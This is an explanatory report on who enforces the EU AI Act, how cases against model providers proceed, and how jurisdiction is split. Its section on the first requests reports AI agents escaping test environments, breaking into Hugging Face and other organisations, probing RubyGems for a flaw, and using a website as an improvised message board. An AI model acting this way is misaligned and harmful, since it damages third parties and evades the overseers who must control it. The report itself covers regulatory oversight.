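# Who enforces the EU AI Act: the AI Office and the national authorities

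## Why the AI Act divides enforcement between Brussels and the member states

Two levels of government enforce the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission in Brussels supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models, while authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the AI systems that people and businesses use.

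That split depends on the difference between a model and a system. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral Large 3, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The Act's preamble explains the legislators' reasoning in numbered paragraphs called recitals. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface.

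Suppose a small firm in Lyon licenses Mistral Large 3 and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Mistral is the provider of the model and answers to the Commission for it, even though Mistral is also French. The Lyon firm is the provider of an AI system, which is high-risk because hiring is among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The firm answers to a French authority, as does a French employer that buys the tool (a "deployer" under the Act).

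A company that puts its own model into its own product has both sets of duties. The same goes for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), because the European Commission treats them as systems that typically contain a GPAI model.

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, sets out the roles of the bodies involved. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that carries out its tasks under the Act. In each member state, a market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. A notifying authority designates the independent assessors, known as notified bodies, that check certain high-risk systems before they are sold. The AI Board, with one representative per member state, advises and coordinates. The scientific panel, a group of independent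 experts chosen by the Commission, advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks.

### How the division arose

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and modelled it on EU product-safety law. Under product-safety law, a manufacturer assesses its own product or has an assessor do it, puts the CE mark on it and can sell it anywhere in the Union, while national inspectors check products on sale. Under the proposal, high-risk AI systems were to carry the CE mark, and the general regulation on market surveillance of products was to apply "in its entirety". A Board chaired by the Commission would give advice. The proposal had no separate regime for models. In a recital, the Commission merely asked suppliers of "pre-trained models", along with other suppliers, to cooperate with the companies building AI systems.

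The Council of the European Union (the national governments) and the European Parliament had to agree on the law's rules for models, and their initial positions differed widely. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note dated 28 November, compares them. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose *systems* that might be put to high-risk uses, and would have let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Parliament wanted the law itself to regulate what it called foundation models directly, before they were built into products.

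Parliament also wanted an AI Office, though one very different from today's. Early in 2023 its two lead negotiators on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, circulated a plan for a body that PYMNTS's *MEPs Push for New Office to Enforce the EU's AI Rulebook* described as a little short of a new EU agency. Conservative members and some governments had previously resisted any kind of enforcement agency, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*. The idea survived, and on 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) records.

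Under the amendments published on EUR-Lex, this office would have been an independent body with its own legal personality, staff and budget. Its executive director would have been barred from taking instructions from any government. Only the national authorities would have had votes on its management board, where the Commission would have held a non-voting seat.

The office could issue opinions, mediate between authorities, coordinate joint investigations, keep a record of large training runs and hold regular talks with the developers of foundation models. Its list of tasks included no power to fine anyone or take a product off the market. Parliament instead extended the market surveillance regulation to foundation models and gave enforcement to national authorities. It added that the EU should consider creating a full agency if the office proved too weak.

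So neither side had started with the idea that the Commission itself should enforce rules on model makers. That idea appears in the November note, in which the Council's presidency merged the two positions and argued that new rules for models would need "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". National authorities would still oversee AI systems, and the AI Office would sit inside the Commission for "the most effective use of resources".

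Parliament and the Council each got part of what they wanted. Parliament got duties written specifically for AI models, a body called the AI Office, as it had proposed, and an advisory forum of outside interests. The Council kept its AI Board and each government's freedom to appoint several authorities, whereas Parliament had wanted a single supervisor in each country. The draft gave the Commission "exclusive powers" over the chapter on models, and Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that the final law has nearly the same sentence.

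### The reasons for each half

In recital 162, which Springlex prints beside Article 88, the legislators justify central supervision of models as a way to make best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level". The recital contains nothing about how many companies make such models or where the models are sold, so a fuller explanation has to come from the negotiating texts and the market.

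Parliament's amendments help explain why one office oversees foundation models. A single model can end up in countless products, so a fault in it turns up in many countries at once, and 27 national authorities would be examining the same model. Parliament also wrote in 2023 that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development. Few companies train the most capable models, so one office can get to know all of them, whereas most national authorities would rarely have a case.

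National enforcement also posed a practical difficulty. Parliament's amendments gave the lead in any case involving several states to the authority of the country "where the infringement took place". That rule works tolerably for a faulty hiring tool in one country, but it is hard to apply to a California company that has written inadequate documentation for a model sold throughout the Union.

For AI systems, the considerations favour national enforcement, mainly because regulators already exist. In the 2021 text, the authority that inspects a medical device also inspects the AI inside it, and a bank's financial supervisor checks the bank's AI. A central office would have had to duplicate that knowledge sector by sector. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened the AI Office's competence over systems but still left certain fields that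 have specific sectoral supervision to the national authorities.

Most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and a firm of five people with a question about its hiring tool is better off with an authority that works in its own language. The 2021 proposal described translation as a significant cost for small providers and allowed national authorities to give them guidance. National authorities also have local knowledge, though this advantage is harder to document. Whether a tool treats job applicants or benefit claimants fairly depends partly on national employment and welfare law.

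The presidency added that national market surveillance was "well-functioning". Its note gives no evidence for this, and it was referring to the surveillance of products such as toys and machines. Inspecting a ranking algorithm for bias takes a different skill, which many of these authorities have had to learn from scratch.

### The comparison with the GDPR

The EU could have used the enforcement model of its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). National authorities enforce the GDPR against everyone, including the largest technology companies. Marcelin explains that in cross-border cases they must cooperate through a "one-stop shop" and under new procedural rules. The authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead, and the others can object to its draft decisions. The European Data Protection Board issues guidance and opinions, and can settle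 disputes between authorities with a binding decision.

Compared with the GDPR, the AI Act centralises enforcement more for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and less for AI systems. No national authority can fine a model provider for breaking the chapter on GPAI models, although an authority may ask the Commission to use its powers. Centralising enforcement for models avoids a known weakness of the GDPR's one-stop shop. Many American technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the GDPR's effect on them depends heavily on the Irish regulator.

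For most systems, however, the Act has no lead authority. If the Lyon firm sells its tool in Spain and Poland, authorities in all three countries can open investigations. They can agree to investigate jointly, but the French authority has no special standing, and the AI Board, unlike its GDPR counterpart, cannot settle disagreements between them with a binding decision.

### Two objections

Critics of national enforcement expect it to be uneven. Marcelin reports researchers' warning that the Act still relies mainly on decentralised enforcement, which may lead to this result. Parliament also warned in 2023 that diverging interpretations could leave people in some countries less protected than in others. The start has not been reassuring. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states.

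Defenders of this arrangement can point to harmonised European standards, though few exist so far. If a company follows one, its system is presumed to comply, so inspectors in Lisbon and Copenhagen would judge it against the same document. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing updated that month.

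The Act also has a safeguard procedure, under which the Commission can decide whether a national measure against a system is justified when another state objects. This restrains an authority that goes too far but does little about one that never opens a case, which is the more likely failure when an authority has few staff. The objection about uneven enforcement is therefore largely right for ordinary systems. Some unevenness comes with using regulators who already know their sectors, and the alternative was a central office with expertise in medical devices, credit and policing in two dozen languages.

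The other objection is that the AI Office may not be independent enough. The Commission enforces the rules on models, but it also runs much of the EU's industrial policy and proposes EU laws, including the 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act. The Act aims both to protect people and to encourage the use of AI. The Commission might hesitate to pursue a difficult case if it wants European AI companies to grow or wants to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Article 88 also lets the Commission organise the Office as it likes. The November 2023 draft barred members of the scientific panel from taking instructions from anyone, but it did not give the officials they advise the same protection.

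There are serious arguments for giving the Commission enforcement powers. It already enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest platforms, and the legislators treated that experience as a reason to give it more AI work in 2026. A company facing a fine has a right to be heard, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The independent office that Parliament wanted would have had no power to impose fines.

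Court review protects companies from excessive enforcement, but the worry about the Commission's independence is mostly that it will enforce too little. If the Commission never opens a case, there is no fine for a judge to review. A better answer is that outsiders can press the Commission to act. The scientific panel can issue alerts, national authorities can make requests, and companies that build on a model can file complaints. None of them can force the Commission to open a case, so the worry remains partly justified.

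### When the rules apply

Much of the enforcement assigned to the member states has not yet begun. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. The legislators cited missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Model providers had to comply with their duties under the Act from August 2025, but the Commission could fine them only from August 2026. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the European Commission says the Act applies from 2 August 2027. The other dates below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

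| Date | What applies | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices | National authorities |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers; deadline for states to name their authorities | Commission, for the GPAI duties |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against GPAI model providers, including fines | Commission |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for certain AI systems | National authorities; AI Office for systems in its remit |
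| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | National authorities; AI Office for systems in its remit |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Commission |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring | National authorities; AI Office for systems in its remit |
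| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I | Mostly national product regulators |

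## How to tell which authority is responsible

A company can answer to different authorities for different parts of one product, so the first step is to identify the duty at issue. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026, and the questions below follow the amended version.

1. Does the duty fall on the provider of a GPAI model (Article 88)? If so, the Commission alone enforces it. Examples are the duty to document the model and, for a GPAI model with systemic risk, the duty to assess and reduce that risk. If the duty concerns an AI system, go on to question 2.
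2. Did the same provider, or providers within the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group), develop both the system and the GPAI model it is based on (Article 75(1)(a))? If so, the AI Office is responsible, subject to question 4.
3. Is the system a very large online platform or search engine, or part of one (Article 75(1)(b))? The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA) when they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Office is responsible for the AI systems in them, whoever made the model. If the answers to questions 2 and 3 are both no, a national authority is responsible.
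4. Does an exception apply to a system that only question 2 brought to the AI Office (Article 75(1)(a)(i) to (iv))? National authorities keep four groups of systems:
   - systems related to products under Annex I, such as medical devices;
   - systems for critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2);
   - certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions themselves provide;
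   - systems for the administration of justice (part of Annex III, point 8).
5. Is the company only a deployer (the last subparagraph of Article 75(1))? The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking. Every other deployer answers to a national authority.

Under Article 74(9), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's internal privacy regulator, is the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions, except for the Court of Justice when it is acting as a court.

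The AI Office enforces all the duties in the Act that apply to systems in its remit. These include the prohibitions in Article 5, the transparency rules in Article 50 and, once they apply, the high-risk rules for Annex III uses. If such a system is high-risk, its provider must report serious incidents to the Office. If it also needs an independent assessment before sale, the Office is responsible for the assessment, although notified bodies carry it out.

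The exceptions in question 4 appear in Article 75(1)(a) but not in Article 75(1)(b). Going by the wording, the AI Office remains responsible for an AI system inside a designated platform even if the system is related to an Annex I product.

The exception for police, border and financial bodies depends on who provides the system. If a police force builds an evidence-weighing tool on its own model, a national authority supervises it. If a model company builds the tool and sells it to the police, the AI Office supervises the company, and a national authority supervises only the police force, as the deployer.

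This exception is also badly drafted. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but that paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, deals only with financial institutions. Taken literally, the condition would leave police and border authorities with no exception. It makes better sense to apply the condition only to financial institutions, whose exception then covers high-risk systems directly connected with their financial services.

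### Five examples

If Google offers Gemini 3 to software developers with inadequate technical documentation, only the Commission can enforce the documentation duty, because it falls on Google as the provider of a model (question 1).

The European Commission's complaint forms are divided the same way. A firm that builds on Gemini can use the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. The *AI Act complaints tool* covers the AI systems that the AI Office supervises and excludes complaints about the duties of model providers.

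The Commission supervises the model underlying ChatGPT under Article 88. The chatbot itself is an AI system, and because OpenAI develops both the system and the model, Article 75(1)(a) makes the AI Office responsible for it. On 31 August 2026, the Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to be classed as one (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Article 75(1)(b) therefore applies as well. An accountancy firm whose staff use ChatGPT is a deployer and still answers to its national authority.

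A French authority is responsible for the Lyon firm's hiring tool, which is built on Mistral's model, because the firm is outside Mistral's group and the tool is not in a designated platform. If Mistral had built the same tool, the AI Office would be responsible, because hiring is not among the exceptions.

If LinkedIn, a designated platform, built the Lyon firm's tool into its site, the firm would answer to the AI Office for that system instead. LinkedIn, however, would be the deployer of another company's system, so on the wording of Article 75(1) it would answer to a national authority for its own use. This result is odd because the rule is meant to bring the supervision of platforms together.

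Suppose a company trains a GPAI model and builds it into a device for reading X-rays. Question 2 points to the AI Office, but medical devices come under Annex I, so the exception makes national authorities responsible for the system. Under Article 74(3), the responsible authority is the one that already inspects medical devices, unless the member state has chosen another. The Commission still supervises the model. A general health chatbot from the same company would stay under the AI Office if it did not count as a medical device, so who supervises a product can depend on how its purpose is described.

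In the last example, a bank buys a ready-made chatbot from the company that made its model. The AI Office supervises the seller. The exception for financial institutions does not apply, because the bank did not provide the system. A national authority supervises the bank as a deployer. For high-risk uses directly connected with the bank's financial services, such as assessing loan applicants, that authority is normally the financial supervisor.

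The bank can also become a provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the Act's definition of a provider as one that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A bank that commissions a chatbot and puts its own brand on it may qualify. It would then be the provider of a system based on someone else's model, and national authorities would supervise the system as well as its use.

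### How the Omnibus changed the rule

The original Article 75(1), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* reproduces, was much shorter.

| | Original text (2024) | Amended text (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office's role | Powers to monitor and supervise compliance | Exclusive competence for supervision and enforcement |
| Link between model and system | Same provider | Same provider or same undertaking |
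| AI in designated platforms and search engines | No rule | AI Office |
| Exceptions | None | Four groups of systems, listed in question 4 |
| Deployers | No rule | AI Office only if the deployer is also the provider or in the same undertaking |

The original article did not make the Office's powers exclusive. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 161* went further, stating that, to avoid overlapping competences, supervision should take place at Union level where one provider supplied both model and system, and that national authorities would be responsible "in all other cases". That division is now out of date. The AI Office has gained responsibility for AI inside large platforms, whoever made the model, and national authorities now supervise the excepted systems, including the X-ray device above, which the 2024 text would have placed under the AI Office.

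The reference to undertakings closed a gap. Under the old wording, a group could develop its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another, then argue that the model and the chatbot had different providers.

The Commission proposed the new arrangement in November 2025. Its draft already gave the Office exclusive competence and extended that competence to the large platforms and search engines, but its only exception was for products under Annex I. Recital 32 of the final regulation cites the Commission's existing role under the DSA, the platforms' reach and their potential to cause large harms to society as reasons for including them.

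In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor were concerned that the AI Office's new powers might overlap with the Supervisor's independent oversight of EU institutions. Recital 31 now states that the Office's competence does not cover systems that those institutions supply or use.

Governments were concerned about the fields they already supervised, including finance. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects remarks from 21 member states. In it, Ireland asked for a definition of "financial institution", perhaps as a list of the relevant laws, like the list of product laws in Annex I. The final text includes the exception but no such definition.

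Parliament and the Council kept the exception for products and added the other three. Parliament approved the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

The Commission's guidance does not exactly match the regulation. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* found that the page for complaints about AI systems leaves out the exception for police, border and financial bodies. The page also lists all of Annex III, point 8, as an exception, whereas the regulation excepts only the part on the administration of justice. Point 8 also covers systems meant to influence elections, which stay with the AI Office if one company made both the system and the model. The regulation prevails, but people deciding where to complain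 are more likely to read the page.

### Where the test is hard to apply

It is hard to tell which authority is responsible for an AI agent because agents often have no fixed purpose. When a model provider sells an agent under its own name, based on its own model, the AI Office is responsible. But the customer may connect the agent to its own software, write the agent's instructions and use it for a purpose the seller did not intend. If the customer uses it to sort job applications, Article 25 of the Act can make the customer the provider of a high-risk system, because the customer has changed the system's purpose. A national authority would then be responsible for the system. Some agents also pass tasks between models from several companies, and Article 75(1)(a) has no rule for a system that is only partly based on its maker's own model.

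Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, can make it unclear who developed the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the fine-tuning takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few firms come near that threshold. If the Lyon firm exceeded it, the firm would be the provider of both a GPAI model and the hiring tool based on it, and supervision of the tool would pass from the French authority to the AI Office. The threshold is only indicative, and the Commission wrote it to decide who has the duties of a model provider. It is unclear whether it also determines who "developed" a model under Article 75.

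It can be hard to tell whether a company belongs to the same undertaking as a model maker. The Act does not define "undertaking". In EU competition law the word means a single economic unit, which can include several companies, usually because a parent has decisive influence over the others. A wholly owned subsidiary is an easy case, but a joint venture, or an application company in which a model maker holds 30% of the shares, may require a close look at who controls it. A change of ownership can also change which authority is responsible. If Mistral bought the Lyon firm, the AI Office would probably take over supervision of the firm's tool, even if its code stayed the same. Article 75 contains no rule for an investigation that the French authority had already begun.

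The overlap with the DSA affects ChatGPT, which qualified as a search engine because of its search function. That function had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine thought that the designation decision did not separate the functions. They left open whether the chat function would ever be designated in its own right.

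The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, citing Politico, described a narrower designation, under which the DSA should cover a request for the names of local election candidates but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. The Commission had not yet published the full decision, so neither reading was certain.

Under the AI Act, OpenAI answers to the AI Office on either reading, because it makes both the model and the chatbot. The scope of the designation could still matter for a new feature, for example one that counted as a medical device. If the feature were part of the designated search engine, the AI Office would remain responsible for it under Article 75(1)(b). Otherwise, the national authorities would be responsible under the exception for Annex I products.

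Under recital 32, designation also makes the DSA's required risk assessments, safeguards and audits the "first point of entry" for examining AI in the service. EACCNY's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, which reprints the Commission's announcement, gives January 2027 as the deadline for ChatGPT to meet these extra DSA duties. The AI Office can still investigate and penalise breaches of the AI Act. Authorities enforcing either law must take account of final fines imposed under the other for the same conduct.

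*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, of how the two laws fit together for ChatGPT. Böswald treats the DSA as the main law for risks from the product's design and use, such as those to elections and children. The DSA does not regulate how companies build or train models, so the AI Act is still needed for that. The documents a company prepares under one law can inform its work under the other but not replace it.

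Böswald sees the main remaining gap as institutional, and recommends that the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. That is sensible, but under recital 32 officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

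## How the AI Office investigates the provider of a general-purpose model

Articles 89 to 94 and Article 101 of the Act govern a case against a company that makes a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office investigates, and the European Commission takes the binding decisions and sets any fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed procedure. It came into force on 10 August 2026, two weeks before the Office sent its first formal questions.

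### What can start a case

Under Article 89 the Office monitors providers on its own initiative, partly through simple checks. Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used to train its model, but many had published little or nothing when, in August 2026, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions.

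Article 89 also lets a downstream provider, such as the Lyon firm with its hiring tool, file a reasoned complaint against the maker of the model it builds on. If the Commission opens proceedings on a complaint and later wants to drop them, it must first hear the complainant. People who work with a provider can report suspected breaches in confidence through a whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

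Under Article 90, the 60-member scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk category.

A case can also start with an incident report from the provider. Article 55 requires the provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay, but it is unclear how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes three incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The company reported the most serious, a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It filed no report when its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board, or when they targeted RubyGems, a software registry.

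Independent researchers, not OpenAI, made the RubyGems incident public. They said the agents had looked for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI answered that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest of their account. Euractiv inferred that the company may interpret the reporting duty narrowly. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

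### Questions, access and measures

The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. The request states its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants and a deadline. A provider risks a fine if its answers are incomplete or misleading. According to Euractiv, if the provider does not answer at all, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can also lead to a fine.

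If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, the Office can evaluate the model. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must consult the AI Board before any evaluation. Before asking for access to the model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

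The Commission can demand access to a model through an API, the interface that ordinary business customers use to send inputs and receive outputs. Under the implementing regulation, it can also demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. Its evaluators can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logs that would record their work. Otherwise, the company could see the tests and prepare its next model for them.

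The Commission can have independent experts carry out the evaluation, selecting them through an open call or appointing them directly from the scientific panel. In judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider under evaluation can raise objections. This check makes the result more credible but may leave few candidates, since many people who can test the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

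Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but withdrawal has little effect once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

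In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the evidence points at first sight to a breach and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A provider might challenge this power in court. The regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its legal basis, one on the arrangements for evaluations and one on the procedure for fines, and neither clearly covers a temporary ban.

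### Fines and time limits

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full file, but they may not share its contents with the provider that hired them.

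The Commission can fine a provider that breaks its duties under the Act, answers a request falsely, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher:

- With a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, so the maximum fine is €600 million.
- With a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million.

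The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, but the Commission must keep any fine it imposes proportionate.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts this period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

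The European Union's Digital Omnibus gives the Office separate powers over the AI systems in its remit, such as ChatGPT. Under Article 75a, officials can enter a company's premises in the Union, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. They can get police help if the company obstructs them, and they need a judge's authorisation where national law requires one. Articles 91 to 93 include no right to enter a model provider's premises. The Office can also accept binding commitments from a company, order it to preserve data and charge it for the cost of dealing with a breach. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If a company still does not comply, the Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover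 for each day of delay.

### The first requests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The Commission's power to fine model providers took effect two days later.

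Accounts differ on how the Commission learned of the Hugging Face break-in. Euractiv treats OpenAI's notice to the AI Office as an incident report under the Act. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. Both can be true, since a company can file a report and also speak to officials. It is well established that OpenAI itself told the Office, but the evidence that it did so before the public knew is weaker because it rests on one remark in an article of uncertain origin.

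Sources also disagree on the date of the first requests. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August. That date fits what Virkkunen told Euractiv for an article of 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October. The news agency dpa-AFX also reported on 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies after the attacks.

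Most likely, the first round of requests went out on 24 August and the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. It is less clear whether the October reports describe new letters. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She had listed the same topics in August, so some of the October reports may be about the August letters.

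The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk were also asked about their Article 55 duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. Some providers received no such request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

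Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the formal requests. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient, so it made formal requests.

The Commission asked both companies more questions in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

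On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

### Whether the Act covers testing before release

Any case over the break-ins will have to deal with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market. The exemption lets companies and universities experiment without first meeting the Act's requirements. Both break-ins happened during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers say the exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times called the Hugging Face break-in a murky area for enforcement for the same reason.

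People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it requires providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the Act ignored everything before release, the reference to development would have little effect.

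One could argue that Article 55 applies only to companies that already have such a model on the market. If so, it matters which models took part in the tests. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. The unsigned article mentioned above describes only the other one as unreleased. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it hard to present its test as pre-release research. The companies have a stronger defence for a model that nobody outside the companies could use yet.

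The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, so it poorly describes an agent that escapes by accident and breaks into another organisation, even though that agent has reached the real world.

The companies may also have a defence based on timing. Both break-ins took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine, and a court might not allow a fine for conduct that had ended by then. This defence would not cover a failure that continued after that date, so the Commission's safest case would concern what each company did from August onwards about the risks of models already on the market. The November questions about changes in safety practice would help build such a case.

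### Staff and budget

The AI safety unit, which examines how the most advanced models handle risk, has roughly 40 people. In late July, Stan said it had 36. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that two days later a Commission official put the number at 38, with 34 more in the regulation and compliance unit, out of 145 staff in the whole Office. The New York Times reported about 40 in the safety unit in September.

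The unit may not have grown over the summer. Before August, Virkkunen had already told a member of Parliament that it had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By any of these counts, the unit is roughly a quarter of the Office.

McNeil wrote on 31 July that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people, but Soares had reported a day earlier that the Commission had only proposed those posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Bertuzzi (2025) had reported earlier, in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, that the Office wanted another 53 people, partly to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out AI systems.

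The only available figure for the AI Office's budget is €46.5 million, from 2025, before the Office's remit over AI systems widened. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* took the figure from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared it with the £100 million the UK's AI Security Institute started with. At least two people left the Office for that institute in 2025.

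About 40 specialists can probably read and question the answers of a handful of leading companies, but they would find it much harder to evaluate several models with full access to the weights while colleagues take on the new work on AI systems. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Outside experts can help, but officials still have to choose and direct them and defend the results in court.

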